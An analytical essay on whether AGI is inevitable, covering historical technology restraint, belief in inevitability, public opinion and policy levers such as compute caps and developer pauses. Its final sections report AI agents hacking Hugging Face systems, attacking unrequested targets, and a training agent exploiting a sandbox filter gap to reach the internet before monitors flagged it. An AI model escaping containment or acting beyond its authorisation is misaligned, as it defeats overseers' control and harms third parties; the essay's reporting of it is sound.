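Barnett and colleagues, who argue that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, cite three failed attempts to control a technology. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given the government a way to read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread across the internet.

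According to Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic script from the fifteenth century to the eighteenth, which delayed the spread of printed books in the Islamic world by centuries. Historians dispute how formal the ban was, but Arabic-script printing was certainly rare there for a very long time. Research Money adds that the delay held back economic development. The case therefore fits Dafoe's theory that refusing a useful technology puts a society at a growing disadvantage, but not the idea that refusal fails quickly.

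The other two governments were trying to stop others from getting a technology that already existed, not to give it up themselves. Britain used its machines at home, and American agencies used strong encryption. Stopping others is usually harder than forgoing a technology, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues, because a copier knows that the technology works and can use existing designs and skills. Smuggling is therefore better evidence of what would happen after someone built AGI than of whether its leading developers could agree not to build it. The two situations differ less than they did a few years ago, since much of what it takes to train a powerful model is already widely known.

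### Whether restraint works only on dispensable technologies

To explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed, Barnett and colleagues propose that a technology is easy to restrict when substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price, as coal, oil and gas did in place of nuclear energy. They acknowledge that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but say we can learn little from it because any competitive advantage would take decades or centuries to arrive. They expect people to be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but not to forgo it.

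The table below gives rough scores for the six cases, the three failures and AGI, to test the rule. The last column shows how dangerous the people doing the work thought it was to themselves or their own side.

| Technology | Close substitutes | Advantage arrives | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Perceived danger to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few | In years | Few at first | Low | High at first |
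| Human cloning | Yes | In decades | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Low |
| Heritable editing | Often | In decades | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Low |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Uncertain | Dozens of states | Low | High |
| Nuclear weapons | Only an ally's protection | At once | Dozens of states | Medium | High, from retaliation |
| Nuclear power | Yes | In years | Dozens of states | High | Medium |
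| Printing press | No | In years | Many printers | Medium | Low |
| Industrial machinery | No | In years | Many firms | Low for designs | Low |
| Strong encryption | No | At once | Anyone with a computer | Very low | Low |
| AGI | Disputed | Probably quickly | Few now | Disputed | Disputed |

The rule fits these cases fairly well. Cloning, heritable editing, biological weapons and nuclear power all had substitutes or offered a slow or doubtful advantage, and none of the three failures did. Asilomar doesn't contradict the rule, since the scientists only paused. Thierry's further examples mostly fit too. The United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, but passengers could still take ordinary jets, and European farmers who went without genetically modified crops could plant conventional ones.

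Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons to show that states won't give up a uniquely powerful technology. Most states that had the bomb kept it, but many others went without it, despite its immediate and enormous advantage. A defender of this rule can say that West Germany and Japan had a substitute in American protection. That's fair, but it weakens the rule as an argument for inevitability. If an ally's promise counts as a substitute, governments can create substitutes through diplomacy, so whether people can do without a technology doesn't depend on the technology alone.

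Nobody ran a human challenge trial of a covid vaccine until after regulators had approved several vaccines by ordinary methods. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Korzekwa reports that such trials might have made covid vaccines available over a month sooner, which could have saved thousands of lives and at least billions of dollars. Ordinary trials were a substitute, but they took longer at a time when speed mattered most.

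Korzekwa's explanation is that much of the benefit would have gone to people who weren't making the decision. A drug company couldn't have captured most of it, and a regulator who approves something harmful gets more blame than one who blocks something useful. He thinks the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who would have gained. The same doubt applies to geoengineering. He estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but no single actor would collect most of the gain.

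A better rule would therefore be that restraint is hardest when the advantage is quick and goes to the people who decide whether to proceed. Under this rule, restraint on AGI looks harder, because developers expect to profit from it directly. But nine cases are too few to establish which column matters most. Even with only two possible entries per column, five columns would allow 32 combinations, and the cases where restraint lasted tend to score well on several columns at once.

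### Where AGI falls

AGI looks most like the technologies that past attempts failed to delay or stop in one respect, which is how soon its advantage would arrive. Developers don't have to wait for AGI to profit, because they can sell each model along the way. Maas listed several features that seem to have helped when a country or company held back on its own, including a long and uncertain path with no profitable product before the end, strong control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged that AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. Public aversion has grown since then. Lovely reported in 2025 that opposition to AI had grown as the technology spread, and that large majorities of Americans opposed superhuman AI in the few polls that asked about it.

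*Efficacy of AI activism* records the objection that earlier campaigns never faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or policymakers who considered the technology uniquely important for competitiveness. The objection seems right about cloning but is less convincing about nuclear weapons, which many governments thought vital to their survival, although no large consumer industry sold them.

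Whether AGI has a substitute depends on what people want from it. Barnett and colleagues think nothing short of full automation can match it. Lovely argues that countries could keep using existing systems and develop specialist AI for medicine or the climate. As existing models improve, a country gives up less by stopping with them. But defence ministries might not accept a substitute that satisfies customers, because the country would still worry about a rival that went further.

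Only a few organisations can now train the most capable models, which makes AGI look more like a nuclear programme than like encryption. *The Tragedy of Productivity* nevertheless rates the number of actors in AI governance as high, because it also counts states and the companies that deploy AI. Even the number of organisations able to train these models could grow as training gets cheaper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies largely on the fact that making advanced chips is complex and centralised, but it would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms because they could make training cheaper.

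People disagree most about how visible AGI development would be. A large data centre is easy to see, but Korzekwa points out that one training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on a theory that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish a military technology from civilian ones and when it isn't integrated into the economy. It concludes that control of AI in general would probably fail, but that superintelligence might be controllable because its development would look different from most civilian work and nobody would depend on it yet. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls civilian and military AI inseparable. That view fits frontier development better as of late 2026, since companies are pursuing AGI by improving general models they already sell, although a training run far larger than any before it might still stand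 out.

Restraint would also be harder to verify once a dangerous system existed. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and notes that once such a system existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters capable of running it.

Developers do not always stop when they believe a technology endangers them. Lovely writes that the heads of the top AI companies regard extinction caused by AI as a real possibility, a far worse danger than the one that halted the DNA experiments, yet they have kept building. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they would lose a great deal by stopping alone, and they may think they can control what they build. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that a disaster would harm the winner of the race too, but concedes that this matters only if developers take the risk into account. BlueDot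 Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that people had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities before governments tried to control them, whereas AI might give no comparable warning. It also notes that enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once the arsenal can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances add little.

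Past restrictions on technologies could also succeed despite some failures, whereas an AGI ban might not. Nine nuclear states are much safer than 25, and someone worried about nuclear waste would think two power plants about twice as bad as one. But Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a secret project like the Soviet one could defeat a permanent ban that every other country obeyed. A delay, however, would have done some good even if somebody eventually broke it.

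## How belief in inevitability changes decisions

People are more likely to try to delay AGI if they think they can. If investors, researchers, legislators and rival developers all expect AGI to arrive whatever they do, each has less reason to hold back, and their combined decisions may help make the belief self-fulfilling by bringing AGI closer.

### How a prediction can help to fulfil itself

Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The rumour looks accurate afterwards, although it was false when people began repeating it.

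An AI project could work similarly. Suppose investors will fund it only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of success, and its real chance is 10% without their money and 70% with it. Investors who believe the chance is 70% will fund it, those who believe it is 10% won't, and either belief will turn out to be correct. But a belief can make itself true only if the outcome depends heavily on what the believers do. If the money raised the chance only to 20%, the optimists would be wrong however confident they were.

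Moore's law is an example from computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the prediction held partly because firms organised themselves to meet it. A chipmaker that expected its competitors to keep to the schedule had to do the same or sell outdated chips. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps so that suppliers knew which improvements chipmakers would need and when. Kurzweil used the growth of computing speed as evidence for a law of accelerating returns, but the industry had planned some of that growth around the trend it expected.

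Planning couldn't overcome every obstacle. Chipmakers also wanted clock speeds to keep rising, but these mostly levelled off in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot. Shared expectations helped firms coordinate on improvements that were physically possible.

In AI, the process could begin with money. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the promise of imminent AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment. That money buys chips and data centres, which make AGI more likely. A researcher who thinks AGI is dangerous but certain may join a leading developer in the hope of making it safer, and end up helping to build it sooner. Rivals hurry too. Fisher and Severini point out that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. People may then take the faster progress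 as proof that nobody could have stopped it.

Legislators who believe AGI is inevitable may turn from shaping the technology to coping with its effects. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds this in a 2025 video by Senator Bernie Sanders, who described AI almost as an outside force acting on Americans. The remedies he proposed there included higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. These would change who gains and loses from AI, but they wouldn't directly change which systems companies build. Still, Sanders wasn't a fatalist, since he insisted that people could prevent the worst outcomes.

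A warning can also start the race it warns about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a new type of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what Szilard and Einstein knew, but Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

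Belief and money aren't always enough to produce a technology, however. According to AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan. The program sought broad advances in AI but didn't meet its own goals. AI Now Institute takes this as a warning about today's spending, but the comparison has become less convincing because current methods have produced far more than those of the 1980s did. Investors in 2026 can point to working products as well as promises, so it is hard to say how much of the investment comes from belief in inevitability and how much from ordinary evidence that AI is useful.

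### Inevitability in the US Senate

The evidence about legislators is more direct. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours. Leach grouped passages of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies developing it are advancing American values.

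William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said at the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because AI methods are widely published and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing. Leach also counts Sam Altman among those who treat AI as inevitable, although Altman never called it that. Altman contrasted giving society time to adjust to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that this contrast leaves out the possibility of not building it.

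The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, used similar reasoning at the second hearing to dismiss a pause. He acknowledged that some experts had called for one, but said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this a "huge magnet" pulling people forward, so his support for the letter shows that a person can think the pull towards AGI is enormous and want to resist it.

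Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI wouldn't happen. That goes too far, because Blumenthal had evidently given up on a pause but not on regulation. A shortage of law enforcement is also a reason to provide more of it, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence from an independent body.

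It's also unclear who influenced whom. Leach presents the senators as taking up ideas from industry, but Booker mentioned the genie two hearings before Dally did. Booker may have heard the phrase from another lobbyist or picked up a cliché. Leach doesn't report having a second person code the testimony, which would have shown whether another reader would find the same themes. Leach also writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but the paper lists 21 witnesses, with eight classed purely as technology industry and five more as having some current or former tie to it.

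Even flawless coding would show only which arguments people used, not whether those arguments changed a senator's mind. Blumenthal may have had other reasons to doubt that a pause could pass, such as lobbying or fear of China, and may have cited inevitability only because it was convenient. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what senators thought before the hearings, or vary the arguments that similar audiences hear.

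### How people respond to what they think is certain

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on other topics. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether people come to like an outcome more when they think it's more likely. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave each of 288 people in California one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. The participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

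Republicans who thought Bush was likely to win rated a Bush presidency higher and a Gore presidency lower than Republicans who thought Bush was likely to lose. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell and liked Bush more as his chances rose, though the Bush result narrowly missed statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

In a second study, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. Students disliked a large increase less when it was more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. People seem to adjust their preferences only when they have something at stake, as nearly everyone would with AGI.

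Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people can view a restriction more favourably when it is certain to take effect, but less favourably when a small doubt remains. They told 76 students that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain viewed lower limits more favourably and those told it was probable viewed them less favourably, with frequent drivers accounting for both effects.

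The second study asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants cared less about being able to use their phones if the ban was certain, and more if officials might still vote it down, even when the chance of that was "quite small". Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

These results suggest that people told AGI is inevitable might look for its good side, while people told it is very likely might be moved to oppose it. But the evidence is only indirect, because nobody asked the participants about AI, and the groups were small, with roughly 25 to 30 people each. Laurin and colleagues also suggest that people might not rationalise a change they knew was certain if it were sudden or abhorrent enough, such as a law making the state arrange all marriages. Some people would probably see superintelligence as that kind of change.

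Kristin Laurin later studied responses to real events in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). People in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it had taken effect, as did people in Ontario with a smoking ban and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, the San Francisco study surveyed 29 people the day before the ban and 50 the following week, so it's weak evidence by itself.

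A larger set of studies by Armin Granulo and colleagues supports this conclusion. *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that the team analysed almost 50,000 European survey responses about workplace smoking bans and found that opposition fell considerably once countries introduced the bans. In one of their experiments, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. Those who thought it was still to come were angrier than those who thought it was already in force. Granulo and colleagues think people focus on their own losses before a policy takes effect and on the benefits to society afterwards.

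If that pattern holds for AI, opposition to AGI could be greatest while it is still a forecast and fade once people live with it. But the same pattern could help regulators, because the policies in most of these studies were restrictions, and people accepted them more easily once they were definite. A firm limit on AI might meet less resistance after it took effect than its supporters expect from the debate beforehand.

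Research on rationalisation also has a mixed record. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes many laboratories' attempt to repeat a classic experiment in which students write an essay supporting higher tuition fees. Contrary to the original result, students who chose to write the essay were no more likely to change their attitude than students who were told to. The experiment tested how people justify their own actions rather than how they respond to likely events, so the result doesn't refute the studies above, but it is a reason to want larger replications of them, especially the older ones.

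### What the public expects and wants

Most Americans are not content with the pace of AI, which suggests that people don't simply come to like whatever they expect. In a February survey, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and only 2% "too slowly". An autumn poll gave almost the same result, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

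Those polls measure what people want, not what they think is possible. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, comes closer to measuring the latter. About 75% expected developers to build "expert-level AI" (roughly AGI), and 15% expected something to prevent it. For "superhuman AI" (roughly superintelligence), the figures were 67% and 23%.

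Most of the same people wanted restrictions, so expecting AGI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting to restrain it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe.

Comparisons between groups in the survey also give little support to the idea that expecting AGI makes people passive. Bryson Gillette tested how much respondents knew about what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 86% thought developers would build expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers, yet high scorers were more likely to support stronger regulation. People who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than average to think something would prevent expert-level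 AI, but 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

These comparisons need some caution because knowledge, age or work in the industry could explain both answers. Some people also seem to have agreed with whatever the survey proposed. Among AI workers, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned the survey. Before giving their predictions, respondents read that several large companies were already working on expert-level AI, which may have made its arrival seem more likely.

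Expecting AGI is also different from thinking nobody can stop it. Someone who says that developers will build it may think governments could prevent them but won't bother, while someone who says it won't happen may expect a technical obstacle and have no faith in governments. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* discussed whether it's too late to stop AI. Of the roughly 1,700 self-selected readers who answered its poll, 46% wanted development stopped immediately.

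Academic research on support for AI regulation has mostly looked at explanations other than belief in inevitability. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by averaging people's agreement with three statements about campaigns and government regulation, then related it to trust and perceived risk. It didn't test whether people who think AI can be slowed are more willing to support slowing it. That would take an experiment like the one in *Wired to fail?* (2026), which concerns climate change. Participants read a text saying that human psychology makes inaction natural, a text about successful climate campaigns, or an unrelated text. They then answer questions about fatalism and whether people can achieve anything together. A version about AGI could show whether calling it "inevitable" reduces support for restraint.

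### Whether inevitability is a story that serves companies

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI. People assume that if one company doesn't build it, another will, and governments get an excuse to do nothing about the harm that existing systems cause. The story also helps the companies that already have the most data and computing power, because it justifies spending more on both. James O'Sullivan made a related argument in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, that inevitability is a story that serves the companies telling it. On this view, Altman's remark that technology happens because it is possible isn't neutral, since his company benefits when people believe it.

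Leach adds that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as fragile enough that strict rules would hold it back. Both claims can be true, because AGI might be certain to arrive somewhere while one country's lead remains easy to lose, and Dally talked about preserving the American lead. But a company that uses the first claim against a pause and the second against regulation should explain whether it means AGI worldwide or one country's lead. If rules in one country can slow its companies, similar rules in every leading country might slow AGI itself.

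AI companies can profit from the claim that AGI is inevitable. That is a reason to check their evidence and ask what they left out, but the claim may still be true. It also has defenders with little to gain from it. Von Neumann and Vinge put forward versions of it decades before anyone could sell a frontier model, and most of the Americans who expect expert-level AI have no stake in an AI company.

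AI Now Institute's own prediction shows why the evidence has to be checked separately. The institute called the models of the time shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then has weakened that part of its case. But its argument that governments use AGI as an excuse to neglect present harms doesn't depend on the forecast, because they can do that whether or not AGI arrives.

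People who say that society can choose have interests too. Campaign groups need supporters to believe that their money and effort will make a difference, and politicians like to promise that they can control events. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some people who warn about AI of being "self-interested opportunists", including chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so he can be suspected of self-interest too.

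AI Now Institute thinks people who warn that AGI could destroy humanity make AI seem all-powerful, which attracts investment and encourages the United States to race China. Einstein's letter, in which he asked Roosevelt to speed up research, makes this plausible. But a warning can also lead people to hold back. Biologists paused their DNA experiments in 1974 after a warning from within their field that specifically asked them to stop.

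The belief that developers have a choice can also be partly self-fulfilling. In the two-developer game with a moderate shared loss, restraint lasts only if each developer expects it of the other, and a developer that thinks nobody has a choice won't expect it.

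## What governments and developers can do about the pace of AI

A developer willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know what they are doing. To slow all developers, a government needs something it can measure and block. The main possible points of control are the chips and data centres that AI runs on, their funding, companies' decisions about training and release, national law, and agreements between states. Different people control these, and they can fail in different ways.

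### Chips and data centres

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is the easiest input to control because so few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore cut most of the world off from new AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it did so to stay ahead of China, not to slow AI as a whole.

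Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to use this concentration to keep anyone from building AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that developers first measure and report, in a standard form that others could verify, how much computation they use to train and run each model. Governments would then set hard caps on both. The training cap is meant to keep a model from becoming too powerful, and the cap on running it is meant to keep it from operating too fast. Laws and security features built into the chips, similar to those in modern phones, would enforce the caps.

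Aguirre would add two rules that don't depend on counting computation. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful. Developers would also have to provide extensive guarantees of safety before developing the most dangerous systems. Companies could still sell what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it isn't highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

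A fixed cap on training compute goes out of date as training methods improve, because models that stay under it can do more each year. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Crossing that threshold triggers extra duties rather than a ban, and developers had crossed it many times by 2025.

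In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safe development depends on three abilities: making each new level of capability safe, judging how risky it is, and holding development back when safety requires it. He calls the third "capability restraint". He thinks control over chips gives governments real leverage, but that one of the main obstacles to slowing AI is research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor or prevent. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the controls becomes more powerful.

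Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A secret project with 1% of the compute behind today's best model could then match that model in about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. If governments found nine-tenths of the project's chips, leaving it with 0.1%, it would need about 6.3 years. If they instead halved the rate of algorithmic progress, so that two years brought what one year used to, the project would need about 8.4 years. On these assumptions, halving the rate of progress would delay the project more than finding nine-tenths of its chips.

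Smugglers can supply such a project with chips, and American prosecutors have charged several groups with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China. A few thousand smuggled chips matter little while a frontier model requires far more, but they matter more as algorithms improve. Inspectors may also struggle to tell permitted from forbidden work, even in a data centre they know about.

A cap on training wouldn't restrict people who use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They don't need a huge training run, and nobody can recall the copies. To restrict them, Aguirre's cap on running models would have to cover even small clusters of chips, so a slowdown would have to begin before a developer released a model that was too dangerous.

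### Money

Investors, banks and the large technology companies decide whether developers can afford the next generation of data centres. In late September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors bought the shares even though the prospectus also warned them that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

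Spending is fairly easy to check when a company publishes audited accounts, but it is harder to control. A successful developer can pay for research out of its own revenue, and a government that wants AGI for military reasons can fund it whatever investors think. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company kept seeking private money.

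Investors don't necessarily punish caution. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed its next model, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence. The delay was also only weeks long, and shareholders might react differently to a year without a new model.

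### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Governments did pay more attention. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and days later Britain held an international AI safety summit. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

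Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now calls for a slowdown but still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to pausing to do laboratory research, but it applies less to the slow work of drafting laws, training inspectors and negotiating with China, none of which needed a more capable model.

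In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from both ends of American politics. No major government adopted the prohibition.

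In the third letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, which is easier to agree on than an immediate halt. The month before, Anthropic had also wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

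### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

A developer's own management can stop a training run faster than any government, and in 2026 OpenAI did so twice.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported at the time that the pause covered only some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and would last two weeks.

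The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An agent that OpenAI was training to find information exploited a gap in the network filters of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It decided to abandon the agent's training run and start a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as usual.

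The second pause lasted about eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later in October, describes moving frontier training into an offline environment and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

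These pauses set OpenAI back, since it scrapped a training run and delayed a release, but the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI was reacting to its own failures, it chose when to resume, and it kept serving customers. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power may give up less by pausing some training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

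Outsiders also had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account. Self-restraint can fail without outsiders noticing, because the people who would have to stop the work may ignore the warnings. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic says it slowed down without an incident forcing it to. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

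A single company can pause briefly, as OpenAI has. Altman told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui noted that agreement could be difficult, and the pauses that followed were OpenAI's alone. Nobody has yet shown that a slowdown can last for years or bind every frontier developer.

### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei tried to extend restraint from one company to everyone. He gave two reasons for writing it. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

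His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess its training as well as its finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
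3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison also shows the evaluators' limits, since American supervisors had identified serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time. Evaluators can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its word, which developers in a race need to know, but someone else must have the power to stop the company.

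Other developers welcomed the essay without committing to anything specific. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains how they would work. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would check it for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and could block a training run as well as a release.

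To pace AI development, Amodei had considered either capping the compute that companies spend on making models more capable or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. It is harder to administer, though, because a regulator can meter compute but can measure capability only with tests, and developers and regulators can keep arguing about whether a test is good enough. Parekh points out that giving a regulator the power to block training is close to requiring a licence to train.

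The speed limit is the most precise part of the proposal. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

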